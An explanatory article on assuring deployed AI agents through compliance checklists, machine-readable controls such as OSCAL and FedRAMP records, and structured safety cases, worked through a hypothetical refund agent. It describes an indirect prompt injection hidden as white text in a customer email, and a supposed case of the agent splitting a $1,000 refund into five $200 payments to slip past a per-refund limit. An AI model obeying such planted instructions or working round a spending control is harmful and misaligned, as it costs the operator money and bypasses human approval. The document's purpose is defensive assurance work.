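# Compliance checklists and structured safety arguments for deployed AI agents

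## What does it mean to assure a deployed AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that act on other systems. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's standards agency, says agents usually consist of at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software that gives the model tools and some discretion over how to use them. NIST limited its questions to systems whose actions leave lasting changes outside the system, which is also a fair way to tell an agent from a chatbot. A chatbot that explains a shop's refund policy changes nothing beyond the conversation, while an agent that pays the refund moves money that someone has to recover if the payment was a mistake.

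Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as being safe enough for a stated use. The international vocabulary standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025) applies the word to the grounds for that confidence, but the idea is the same. A quiet week without a mistake gives a shopkeeper little reason to be confident in an agent for December, which brings more requests, temporary staff and probably more fraud. People generally want grounds for confidence before they depend on a system, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it.

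There are two main ways to assure a deployed AI agent. An operator can show that the agent and the organisation running it meet a list of requirements, or can set out an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent is safe enough for a particular use.

### The refund agent and its hazards

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent has three tools: one reads customers' emails, one looks up orders in the shop's records, and one instructs the shop's payment firm to return money. The agent can issue refunds of up to $200 without human approval, and a member of staff decides anything larger.

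The shop relies on the agent to pay what the shop owes and no more. Customers rely on it to return their money, and not to send it to someone with a similar name. The payment firm carries out the shop's transfer instructions and has to handle the disputes when those instructions are wrong.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. The nearest term in the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary is "dangerous condition", which covers any specified loss, not only injury, so it suits an agent whose mistakes cost money. The standard associates each dangerous condition with the loss that may follow, the events that bring the system into the condition, and the events that turn the condition into a loss. An analyst could describe at least three of the refund agent's hazards this way.

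The agent may be about to pay the wrong person because it has matched a request to another customer's order, or accepted one from an impostor who forwarded a genuine receipt. The loss occurs when the payment firm executes the transfer.

An AI agent may be obeying instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email. For example, an email that looks like an ordinary complaint may contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to approve a full refund and skip the order lookup. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants the instruction in material the agent will read while working, rather than addressing the agent as its user.

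The agent may also pay out too much in total even though each payment looks fine. Five hundred refunds of $180 come to $90,000, and no human reviews any of them. A group of fraudsters could cause this, but so could the agent misreading the returns policy in the same way for every customer who writes in.

### Requirements, controls and safety cases

A requirement is a condition that a standard, law or certificate sets for a system or its operator, for example that a person must approve any payment above a set amount. A control is a safeguard added to meet a requirement, such as the refund agent's $200 limit. Conformance means meeting the listed requirements, regardless of what that shows about safety. A shop with a $200 limit conforms to the payment approval requirement even if nobody thought about why the figure should be $200.

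One definition of assurance in the NIST glossary concerns confidence that the intended controls "are effective in their application", so showing that the controls exist is not enough. A form would record the shop's $200 spending limit the same way whether the shop wrote it into the model's instructions or built it into the refund tool. But a deceptive email might get the agent to ignore a limit in its instructions, while a limit in the tool would block a $201 payment even if the email misled the agent.

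A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. An "assurance case" is the same kind of argument for any property, such as security or accuracy. A very short safety case for the refund agent might read: the agent is acceptably safe for refunds at this shop because the refund tool can pay only the card used for the purchase, the tool rejects any refund above $200, and a separate program stops all payments once the day's total reaches $5,000. Test results and logs would have to support each reason.

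Each statement that needs such support is a claim, and "the agent is safe" is too vague to be a good one. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, a claim can contain a property, limits on its value, the uncertainty about whether the value stays within those limits, a period of time, and the conditions under which the claim holds. For example, a claim about the refund agent could be that, over the next 90 days and with its present model and tools, at most one refund in 10,000 will go to anyone other than the customer who paid. The claim would also state a level of confidence. Someone can check this claim and tell when it has expired.

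Authors disagree about whether a bad safety case is still a safety case. The international standard defines an assurance case as giving a "convincing and sound" argument, so one false premise would disqualify it. In *Explicate '78*, a study for the US aviation regulator, Holloway and Graydon (2018) objected to building such praise into the definition, since a document may be presented as a safety case and turn out on review to be neither convincing nor valid. Their usage is more practical because reviewers need a name for what they are reviewing before they know whether it is any good.

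### Who uses assurance, and for what

The operator, here the shop, uses assurance to decide whether to switch the agent on, how much authority to give it, and when to take some of it back. A buyer uses assurance earlier, to decide whether to purchase the agent from a vendor and which promises to put in the contract. An insurer decides whether to cover the losses, at what premium and with which exclusions, and probably cares more about the total payout than about any single wrong refund. A regulator decides whether to permit the use where the law requires permission, and whether to order changes when something has gone wrong. LOTI's *How to assure trustworthy AI in local government*, guidance from a London public-sector innovation body, includes the public as an audience for assurance, because public bodies depend on people's confidence and consent.

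Who gives the final approval depends on the setting. When there are only two parties, it is often the buyer, as ISO/IEC/IEEE note, and in regulated fields it may be a government body or someone acting for it. When one company develops a product and sells it off the shelf, which is how many shops would get a refund agent, the buyer may have to ask how independent the approver was.

DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper from the UK's technology ministry, names developers, deployers and independent firms as the groups that do assurance work. It counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market in 2024, with independent providers making up a relatively small part of that market. Much of the evidence available to a buyer may therefore come from someone with an interest in the sale.

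### Why agents are harder to assure than ordinary software

Respondents to NIST's request for information widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption, according to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). They also agreed that basic cybersecurity practice still applies but needs adapting. Four features of agents account for much of the difficulty.

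- Developers train an agent's model on data and do not write out its behaviour line by line. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover such a model's capabilities after training, so there is no full specification to test it against.
- Outputs vary. An agent may succeed and then fail at the same task under identical conditions, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that it may reach the same result by different sequences of actions, which complicates compliance audits.
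- The agent works on untrusted input. Anyone in the world can email the shop, and the model receives the customer's complaint and the attacker's instruction in the same form, as text.
- The model and the tools change often, and a model vendor may update the model without the shop's agreement or even its knowledge. Last month's tests then describe a system that the shop no longer runs.

None of these four features is wholly new. Ordinary web software also takes input from strangers, and Lee and colleagues accept that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual drift in how people use a system. But an agent tends to have all four features at once. If the vendor replaces the refund agent's model, the shop has to find out again how the agent reacts to hostile emails. It has to test each email more than once, because the agent may resist an attack the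 first time and fall for the same attack later.

The frequent changes also expose a gap in the standard vocabulary. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard excludes the assurance of ongoing services, and a deployed agent is usually one. The standard's definitions still help, but they fit an agent at release better than the same agent six months later.

### A list of items or an argument for the whole

An assessor using a checklist checks whether each item is present. For the refund agent, the items might be a limit on single payments, a filter for hostile text, a log of every action and a named person in charge. If the operator records the answers in a fixed format, software can do part of the checking.

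Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traced early assurance back to accident investigation. Investigators worked out what had gone wrong, authorities published practices to prevent a repeat, and assurance meant documenting that engineers had followed them. He judged the approach effective where people apply it diligently, as with building codes. A good checklist lets a small company learn from other people's accidents. It also lets a buyer compare two vendors item by item without following anyone's reasoning. Its weakness, in Rushby's account, is that it is based on past failures and does nothing to anticipate new kinds. This matters more as systems become less like their predecessors.

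In a safety argument, the operator has to explain why the items together make this agent safe enough in this deployment. The argument is often drawn as a diagram, but it can also be written in prose. The method can fit a particular system closely and accommodate new kinds of evidence. It is also demanding for the people involved. Rushby, who favours the method, conceded that there is no generally agreed way to assess an argument that falls short of proof, and that reviewers tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe.

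Suppose the shop really has all four items on the list, and they all work. The author of the safety argument must then show that the shop cannot lose more than it can bear. This doesn't follow from the $200 limit on each refund, because nothing on the list limits the number of refunds. If the agent issues N refunds in a day, it can pay out up to $200 × N. The author notices this gap while writing the argument, and the shop adds a daily cap. A checklist can also catch something the argument misses. An author focused on the three hazards may forget to require a log, which even a basic checklist would include. After an incident, nobody could then reconstruct what the agent did.

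Checklists and structured safety arguments differ in degree, because people who write a checklist have reasons for choosing its items, whether or not they write them down. The standard example of a checklist is DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which has 71 objectives for the most critical software. Rushby worked backward from one group of those objectives to its purpose, which was to establish that the software's requirements match those of the aircraft system, with nothing missing and nothing extra. Some objectives in the group support that conclusion directly. Others, such as the objective that the requirements be verifiable, make sense as ways to increase confidence that engineers compared the two sets of requirements properly.

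Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument behind the whole of DO-178C and found the reasons hard to recover. The committee that wrote it had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed on little about why. The reconstruction also revealed an assumption that is easy to miss in the text. Following DO-178C shows that software meets its requirements, but this shows that the software is safe only because a separate safety process, outside the document, ensures that the requirements are right. Holloway and Graydon warned that the guidelines alone would work poorly in fields where software developers write their own requirements. A company that borrows a checklist from another industry runs the same risk, since it gets the items without the surrounding process that made them sufficient.

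Safety cases also rely on checklists. In *The future of goal-based assurance cases* (2004), Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra described three ways to justify a system's safety: argue from claims about its behaviour, show that it complies with accepted standards, or show that its known vulnerabilities do no harm. They expected practitioners to combine them. They thought compliance works well in stable fields whose standards rest on long experience, while an explicit argument is better suited to fast-moving technology. Within a safety case, they accepted compliance as evidence but considered it weaker, because following a rule often has only an indirect link to the property that matters. Other things being equal, they preferred proof or exhaustive testing, followed by statistical evidence.

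Bishop and colleagues also held that nobody can call a component safe in isolation, only show that it meets its specification. The refund agent contains several bought components, including the model. A certificate for the payment firm's software may support the claim that money goes to the account named in the instruction, but the shop needs other evidence that the agent named the right account.

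## What can a machine check about compliance?

When an operator keeps a compliance checklist in a form that software can read, a program can check four different things about each control:

1. The record fits its schema. A schema is a formal description of the fields a record must contain and the values each may take.
2. The record is complete and its links resolve. Every required control has an entry, and every reference in an entry leads to something that exists.
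3. Telemetry shows that the control is switched on. Telemetry is data that a machine takes directly from the running system, as opposed to a person's description of it.
4. A test shows that the control works. A person or a program tries to make the system do what the control should prevent.

The first two levels concern only the record. A shop could pass both without having an agent at all.

### The refund limit at each level

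The shop might write down its refund limit like this:

```yaml
control-id: refund-limit
description: The refund tool rejects any single refund above $200
metric: single_refund_usd
operator: "<="
threshold: 200
if-exceeded: block
risk-id: R-07
evidence: settings/refund-tool.json
```

The metric is the quantity to measure, and the two lines below it set the comparison. The last two lines point to an entry in the shop's list of risks and to a saved copy of the refund tool's settings.

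Suppose the schema requires the threshold to be a number and allows only "monitor", "warn" or "block" on the next line. A program would then reject "about two hundred" as the threshold but accept both 200 and 200,000. Schema conformance lets a buyer's software read a vendor's records, and checking for it catches errors in form, but the check doesn't establish whether the content is true.

At the second level, the program follows the references. It looks up R-07, opens the settings file, and compares the recorded controls with those the shop is supposed to have. This would catch a deleted risk or a missing entry for the daily cap, but the check could still pass if the settings file were an outdated copy from last March.

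For the third level, the program reads the current settings of the live refund tool. If a manager raised the limit to $500 for the Christmas rush and forgot to lower it, the first two checks still pass, but this one fails. The program has to query the copy of the tool that issues real refunds, because a test copy may have different settings.

At the fourth level, a tester requests refunds of $200 and $200.01 and checks with the payment firm which of them went through. A test can reveal faults that don't show in the settings. For example, with the live setting at 200, the tool might ignore the currency and let through a refund of 200 British pounds, which is worth more than $200.

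A pass at a higher level doesn't guarantee a pass at a lower one. For example, a limit can work correctly while the record of it is malformed, and a buyer's software may then report that the control is missing.

### A common format for controls

The Open Security Controls Assessment Language, or OSCAL, is NIST's format for records of this kind. Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, describe six types of OSCAL document, which the standard calls models:

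- A catalog is a library of controls. It might include a general control that limits automatic payments, with the amount left open.
- A profile selects the controls that apply in a particular setting. The shop's profile would include the payment limit and set it at $200.
- A component definition describes how a product implements certain controls. The vendor of the refund tool could write one, and every shop that bought the tool could reuse it.
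- An assessment plan sets out what an assessor will test, when, and against which criteria.
- Assessment results record what happened, with the values measured and the times.
- A plan of action and milestones is a remediation plan. It tracks the repair of controls that failed.

Their list leaves out OSCAL's model for the system security plan, in which an operator describes how a whole system meets its controls.

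An operator can store any of these documents as structured text next to the source code and then see who changed the limit and when. OSCAL probably helps most at the second level. Each result includes its control's identifier, so a program can list every control in the profile that has no result. OSCAL can also hold telemetry and test results, but other software has to produce them.

### FedRAMP and the difference between readable and measured

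FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, began developing the machine-readable format OSCAL with NIST in 2016, but few cloud companies adopted it. In RFC-0024, a proposal from early 2026, FedRAMP reported that it had processed more than 100 authorizations in 2025 under its older process, Rev5, and that none used OSCAL. No formal participant in the first pilot of the newer process, 20x, used it either, although the pilot required machine-readable material. Under Rev5, people still wrote narrative answers by hand for other people to read. FedRAMP described a chicken-and-egg problem, in which agencies had nothing machine-readable to process until the industry produced it, and proposed setting deadlines to solve it.

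RFC-0024 also separated machine-readable records from machine-generated telemetry, which is roughly the boundary between the second and third levels. A record is machine-readable if a computer can easily process it without human help or loss of meaning. A person can type "limit: 200" into such a record without looking at the refund tool. FedRAMP defines "deterministic telemetry" as verifiable data collected directly from an authoritative source through factual, reproducible observation.

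The definition of telemetry excludes the output of generative AI. If the shop asked a language model to inspect the refund tool and describe its settings, the description would not count, even if it was accurate. Presumably, neither would an agent's own account of the refunds it had made. A log that the refund tool writes automatically would be more likely to count.

The proposal was much stricter about the form of records than about telemetry. New Rev5 applicants would have had to submit machine-readable packages from 30 September 2026. Existing providers would have had to do so at their next annual assessment, and those that didn't would have risked losing their certification a year later. FedRAMP only recommended telemetry and let providers decide where it was feasible.

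Almost all commenters asked for more time. In March, FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) limited the full requirement to Class D, the highest of four certification classes. Other Rev5 providers would submit most of their material as semi-structured text.

FedRAMP's final rules came out in June and kept more of the original proposal than the March notice had suggested. For both Rev5 and 20x, *Security Decision Record* (2026) replaces the system security plan with a record that providers in Classes B, C and D must supply in both human-readable form and JSON, a common text format for structured data. *Certification Data Sharing* (2026) also requires providers to use automation to keep the two versions consistent, which should prevent them from giving different limits for the same thing. The same rules require separate material for each service only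 in Class D.

FedRAMP's certification rules (2026) no longer accept OSCAL as a submission format and instead require JSON that is valid against FedRAMP's own schemas. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) still requires agencies' own compliance tools to be able to read and produce OSCAL.

#### What the new schema can catch

FedRAMP (2026) published version 0.0.1 of the schema for the Security Decision Record on 24 June, and it shows how limited the first level can be. At the top level, the schema requires only a link to an overview of the certification package and a list of FedRAMP requirements. The list has no minimum length, so a record with a valid link and an empty list would fit the schema. Most of the other fields hold free text. Evidence can be a log or a configuration, but also a screenshot or a policy document.

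The schema contains stricter rules for individual entries, but they sit under a keyword that is not part of the standard schema language, so ordinary validation software would probably ignore them. The written rule also allows a provider to mark a Rev5 control as "Planned", but the schema's list of permitted values does not include that option. Software that did enforce the stricter rules could therefore reject an honest record while accepting an empty one.

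A program working at the second level would catch the empty list, because it would compare the record with the rules that apply to the provider. But neither level can establish everything the Security Decision Record requires. For each rule, the provider must verify that its implementation is appropriate and validate that it is "in place and working as intended". The quoted phrase combines the third and fourth levels, so a reader has to check which one the evidence supports.

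#### Automated checks under 20x

FedRAMP put its strongest demands for automation into 20x, which left the pilot stage in June, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). The new rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027. FedRAMP (2026) defines Rev5 as based mainly on documented plans and 20x as based mainly on measured outcomes.

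Providers seeking 20x certification have to address a set of short statements about their security. Two of the statements in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) show the difference between the third and fourth levels:

- Automating Configuration Management (KSI-SVC-ACM) requires providers to manage the configuration of their computer systems with automation and to review it persistently for drift, meaning unintended departures from the state that someone assessed. The refund agent's equivalent is a program that compares the live limit with the approved one. This is a third-level check.
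- Testing Recovery Capabilities (KSI-RPL-TRC) requires providers to test persistently whether they can recover from incidents. A setting may show that backups are on, but only a trial restoration shows that the backups are usable. This is a fourth-level check.

FedRAMP uses "persistently" to describe activities that repeat in cycles, possibly at irregular intervals and with gaps. It chose the word because federal security policies had long misused "continuous". A reader of a passed check therefore needs to know when the last cycle ran.

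For each indicator, a Class C provider needs at least two automated methods of checking and results going back six months, while a Class D provider needs at least four methods and results going back 18 months. A new service can build up that history after certification. For Class B, FedRAMP recommends automated methods but does not require them, and in October its *Security Decision Record* (2026) also made historical figures a recommendation instead of a requirement.

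Counting methods does not show whether they are good, since two automated checks could both read the same mistaken setting. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*, a law firm's summary, notes that providers now largely define and justify their own security methods. FedRAMP does require verification that the automation is accurate and sufficient, which still takes people. Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud providers, reports that its assessors now review scripts and code live. Because most providers are only partly automated, the assessors must also write a detailed account of where automation exists and whether its results are accurate.

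### Running a control on an AI model

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues wanted to bring OSCAL to AI. They state that FedRAMP mandates the format for all cloud authorizations, which is hard to reconcile with FedRAMP's count of zero in 2025. Their case for building on OSCAL is weaker without that adoption, but the software they built works regardless.

One extension of OSCAL adds 16 properties to its control entries. One group specifies what a program should compute and what to compare the result with. Others cover when a check runs, what it examines and what happens if it fails. Four identifiers link the control to a risk, the treatment for that risk, a policy and an objective. The last three properties record why the threshold is defensible, how much remaining risk is acceptable, and whom the organisation consulted.

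A control runs in the following steps:

1. A compliance officer writes the controls in a policy file, and a developer adds two short commands to the program that trains the model.
2. The checking software reads each control and finds the function for its metric in a library of 104.
3. The software computes the metric, from the training data or from the model's predictions, and compares it with the threshold.
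4. It writes the value and a finding of "satisfied" or "not satisfied" to an OSCAL results file. A failure also creates an item in the remediation plan.
5. Depending on the control's setting, a failure goes into a log, triggers a warning or stops the program.

Seven probes collect other evidence during the run, such as software versions and hashes of the data and the model. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file.

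Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried this on a credit-scoring model and a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. Two of the five controls use a disparate impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of an outcome by another group's, so 1 means equal rates. The 0.80 threshold for gender comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US guidelines on employment discrimination.

| When | Control | Value | Threshold | Result |
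|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Balance between the two outcomes | 0.429 | above 0.20 | Pass |
| Before training | Gender ratio | 0.818 | above 0.80 | Pass |
| Before training | Age ratio | 0.286 | above 0.50 | Fail |
| After training | Accuracy | 0.795 | at least 0.70 | Pass |
| After training | Gender gap in the model's decisions | 0.012 | below 0.10 | Pass |

The age check failed by a wide margin. If the control had been set to block, training would have stopped there, but the run evidently continued, because there are post-training results. The developers then reweighted the data to reduce the gender gap, which left the age disparity in place. None of the controls after training checked age. Someone who looked only at the later results would see two passed checks, even though the remediation plan still listed the age problem as open.

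The software could establish that 0.286 is less than 0.50, but not that 0.50 was a sensible threshold for age when gender had to reach 0.80. An author can at least explain the choice in the property for justifying a threshold, and a program can check that the field is not empty.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also report a second gender ratio. The positive rate was 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a male-to-female ratio of 0.787. That would fail the 0.80 threshold that 0.818 passed, but either number would pass a schema check. The paper does not specify whether the two ratios describe the same data, so they may come from different portions of the dataset and both be correct. The software already hashes the data, and attaching a hash to each ratio would show whether they describe the same data.

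The results file passed validation against NIST's official schema, but that schema doesn't define the 16 new properties. OSCAL stores property values as text, so the schema would accept either "high" or "0.8" as a threshold. Software that doesn't recognise a property ignores it, which keeps old tools working but may let a misspelled property name go unnoticed. Catching such errors at the first level requires an additional, stricter schema.

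The accuracy and gender gap figures are test results, so this system tests the model itself as well as checking records. The tests are run before release, on data the developer chose. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also applied the system to a medical imaging model they had downloaded ready-made, which is closer to the position of a shop that buys its agent. That trial produced 37 results, but the paper does not report the scores. They did not cover monitoring after release, and they did not test language models or agents. The first author founded the company that maintains the software.

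One proposal for agents is to assure the underlying models first. This would only partly help the shop, because its $200 limit is in the refund tool and would work the same way with any model.

### Five refunds of $200

Suppose a customer returns a $1,000 laptop, and the refund tool rejects the agent's request for the full amount. The agent then sends five smaller requests for the same order.

| Refund | Amount | Is it $200 or less? | Total paid on the order |
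|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | Yes | $200 |
| 2 | $200 | Yes | $400 |
| 3 | $200 | Yes | $600 |
| 4 | $200 | Yes | $800 |
| 5 | $200 | Yes | $1,000 |

This can happen without anyone attacking the agent. The agent may have found that smaller requests go through. The payment firm has no obvious reason to object, because the total matches the purchase and the day's spending is still far below a $5,000 cap.

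The control passes at all four levels: its record fits the schema, the links resolve, the live limit is $200, and the tool rejects a test refund of $200.01. But it only requires each refund *r* to satisfy *r* ≤ 200, while the shop wanted a person to review an order before its refunds totaled more than $200. The control needed to require *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ ≤ 200 for the *n* refunds on an order that nobody has approved.

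The shop can add a second control:

```yaml
control-id: order-refund-total
description: A person approves refunds above $200 in total on one order
metric: unapproved_refunds_per_order_usd
operator: "<="
threshold: 200
if-exceeded: block
```

This control is harder to run than the first because the refund tool needs a record of earlier payments as well as the current request. The test has to be a sequence of requests, such as a $200 refund followed by a one-cent refund. It should also include two simultaneous requests, because the tool might read the old total twice and approve both. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues provide timing options for single runs, regular intervals and sliding windows, but these would not express the rule by themselves, so the metric has to add up the refunds for each order.

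Even then, a customer who bought five $200 items in separate orders could get $1,000 back without anyone's approval. That may be fine if the shop is worried about mistakes on expensive goods, but it may be a serious gap if the shop is worried about fraud by a single customer. Someone at the shop has to decide which risk matters before a program can check the right total.

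## How does a structured safety argument work?

The author of a structured safety argument starts with the conclusion that people want to rely on and works down to the evidence. The argument has seven parts:

- The top claim is the conclusion. For the refund agent, it might be a limit on how much the shop can lose in a day.
- The context describes the setting in which the top claim holds, such as the shop, the dates and the version of the model.
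- The strategy is the author's method of breaking the top claim into smaller ones, for example by dealing with each hazard in turn.
- Sub-claims are the smaller claims. The author can break them down further.
- Evidence consists of the test results, logs, settings and other records that support the lowest claims.
- Assumptions are conditions that have to be true for the argument to work.
- The warrant is the reason why a piece of evidence supports a claim.

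The term "warrant" comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work in the 1950s influenced the pioneers of safety cases. Rushby repeats one of Toulmin's examples: Peterson is a Swede, hardly any Swedes are Roman Catholics, so Peterson is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. The fact about Peterson is the evidence, and the fact about Swedes is the warrant.

The refund agent's warrants are less obvious. Suppose testers hide instructions in 1,000 emails and the agent obeys none of them. This supports a claim about real attackers only if the test emails resemble real attacks and the test copy of the agent behaves like the live one. If the author writes these assumptions down, a reviewer can dispute them.

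### Two ways to draw the argument

Authors usually draw safety arguments in one of two notations. The London firm Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), and the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s. They use different names for much the same parts:

| Part | Name in CAE | Name in GSN |
|---|---|---|
| Something the author wants to establish | Claim | Goal |
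| The reasoning that connects claims | Argument | Strategy |
| A test result or other record | Evidence | Solution |

The arrows in a CAE diagram run up from the evidence to the top claim, while those in GSN run down. More importantly, CAE puts more weight on justifying each step, whereas GSN lets an author connect a goal directly to its sub-goals and leave out the strategy when it seems obvious. Rushby warned that different readers may then fill in different reasons without noticing that they disagree.

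GSN's context boxes can also cause confusion. Suppose a box contains the words "the model and tools in place on 1 December". Some readers would take this as a definition of "the agent", and others as a claim that the shop will keep that model and those tools. If the vendor replaces the model in January, the argument no longer applies on the first reading and contains a false statement on the second.

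### An argument for the refund agent

Here is part of a safety case for the refund agent, with invented test results:

- Top claim: On any day from 1 December to 28 February, wrongful refunds by the agent cost the shop at most $1,000.
  - Context: The agent handles refunds for the shop's own website, with the model and tools in place on 1 December.
  - Strategy: Add up the orders that each hazard could affect in a day, then multiply by the most the agent can pay on one order.
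  - Assumption: The agent can pay at most $200 on one order without staff approval.
    - Evidence: The refund tool paid a test refund of $200 and rejected one of $200.01.
    - Defeater 1: The agent can send several refunds for the same order.
  - Sub-claim 1 (wrong person): The agent pays the wrong person on at most one order a day.
    - Evidence: Staff checked every refund in a 60-day trial and found two such orders, on different days.
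  - Sub-claim 2 (hidden instructions): The agent obeys a stranger's hidden instructions on at most one order a day.
    - Evidence: Testers hid instructions in 1,000 emails and sent each email three times. None led to a refund.
    - Defeater 2: The testers wrote the emails in June, and attackers may have new tricks by December.
  - Sub-claim 3 (too much in total): On at most three orders a day, the agent pays a refund that looks normal but that the shop did not owe.
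    - Evidence: In the same 60-day trial, staff found no more than two such orders on any day.

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them might be wrong. If we set the defeaters aside, the hazards affect at most 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 orders a day, which comes to at most 5 × $200 = $1,000.

Defeater 1 is the split-refund problem, which every check on the refund limit missed. The safety argument exposes this problem because its top claim is about total loss, so the author needs to know the most the agent can pay on an *order*, and the evidence only shows the most it can pay in a single *refund*. If all five orders were for $1,000 laptops, the shop could lose $5,000 in a day.

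The shop can fix this with a limit on total refunds per order. It could also leave the agent unchanged and make a weaker claim, that wrongful refunds cost at most $5,000 a day. The shop already has a separate program that stops payments at that amount, so this claim would hold even if every refund were wrong, and it needs none of the three sub-claims.

Frontier AI developers, who build the most capable general-purpose models, face a similar choice. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that they can make a strong claim or have more confidence in a weaker one. The weaker claim is only useful if the shop can afford the loss, which could be $450,000 over the 90 days at $5,000 a day.

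### Deductive and inductive steps

A step in the argument is deductive if its premises guarantee its conclusion, and inductive if they only make it likely. The step from the three sub-claims and the assumption to the refund agent's top claim is deductive, because it is just arithmetic. The step from 3,000 harmless test runs to a claim about December's attackers is inductive.

Rushby recommended that authors make every step between claims deductive and confine uncertainty to the steps from evidence to claims. He reasoned that an inductive step between claims is a deductive step with a missing premise. If the author knows the premise, it belongs in the argument, and if not, nobody can say how much doubt the gap creates. When every step between claims is deductive, reviewers can check those steps by logic and need only judge whether the evidence is strong enough to treat the claims it supports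 as settled.

One objection is that no list of premises is complete. The refund argument also depends on the payment firm not paying twice, and a critic could always add another condition like this. Rushby replied that calling the step inductive doesn't help, because it gives no information about the conditions that the author missed. An author who commits to a definite list at least gives reviewers specific premises to challenge. He admitted that it was not yet clear whether authors could follow his recommendation in practice. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a framework he later developed with Bloomfield, keeps the preference for deduction but permits inductive steps where absolutely necessary.

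Lee and colleagues think AI safety cases need several kinds of reasoning, including statistics, analogies with similar systems and explanations of past failures. They also think deduction needs stable premises and is rarely sufficient for behaviour that developers discover only after training. Their position and Rushby's are compatible for the refund agent, because its spending limits are fixed and suit deduction, while tests can provide evidence about the model's behaviour. A developer with fewer fixed limits would find Rushby's standard harder to meet.

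### Finding and answering defeaters

Like reviewers, people who write safety cases tend to look for confirmation, which makes it hard for them to find flaws in their own work. Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing challengers, some from outside the company, whose explicit goal is to find those flaws.

Rushby suggested testing a step between claims by imagining a situation in which the conclusion is false and checking whether the premises rule it out. A challenger could try this on the claim that the shop loses at most $5,000 a day. Suppose the day's refunds total $4,900 and the agent requests another refund of $200. If the program stops payments only after the total has reached $5,000, this refund goes through and the total becomes $5,100.

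The challenger examines a step from evidence to a claim by imagining a system that passes the tests but still violates the claim. For example, the agent might ignore hidden text in the body of an email but obey text in an attached photograph. If the testers never tried photographs, their results don't rule this out.

The shop can answer a defeater by changing the agent, collecting more evidence or narrowing the claim. For Defeater 2, it could test again with recent attacks or shorten the period the claim covers. It can also dismiss a defeater, but a later reviewer needs to know why. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written record for each defeater that includes the reason for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind that judgment, and how badly the defeater could damage the argument.

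Some researchers measure confidence by the share of defeaters that the author has eliminated, such as three out of four. Graydon's survey of confidence measures, *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, objects that this fraction means little unless readers know what the four defeaters are, or how thoroughly suitable people searched for others. An author could also inflate the fraction by adding twenty trivial defeaters and answering them all, then report 23 out of 24 while the split-refund problem remained.

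### Can one number express confidence?

An executive who has to approve an agent might prefer a single figure, such as 95% confidence in the top claim. Suppose the top claim follows deductively from *n* claims, and reviewers give those claims probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. There are two simple ways to combine them:

- Sum of doubts: confidence is at least 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)].
- Product: confidence is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ, if the claims are independent.

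Rushby worked through several examples:

| Confidence in the supporting claims | Sum of doubts | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Ten claims at 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ten claims at 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Nine claims at 0.99 and one at 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| One hundred claims at 0.99 | 0 | 0.37 |

He considered both methods too crude and pessimistic to measure confidence in the top claim, but they show how much one weak claim can lower that confidence. The product method also assumes that the sub-claims are independent, but sub-claims 1 and 3 of the refund argument rest on the same 60-day trial, so both could be wrong if the staff checked refunds carelessly.

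Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each of only seven components. They expected this to be very difficult, especially where people have to judge uncertain future events. They noted that several lines of argument for the same claim might give better results.

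Even a correct calculation needs good inputs, and experts can disagree widely about them. Graydon describes a panel of twelve experts who estimated how likely a sample system was to fail. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The average estimates of the other nine appeared to differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with language models in a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's views. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models could all agree on a wrong estimate.

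Combining probability and logic also creates a problem, because evidence can support a claim without supporting something that follows from it. Suppose someone draws a card from a shuffled deck and tells you that it is an ace. The probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1/52 to 1/4. The ace of hearts is red, but the probability that the card is red stays at 1/2. Rushby's remedy was to require evidence for every part of a claim, here both "ace" and "hearts".

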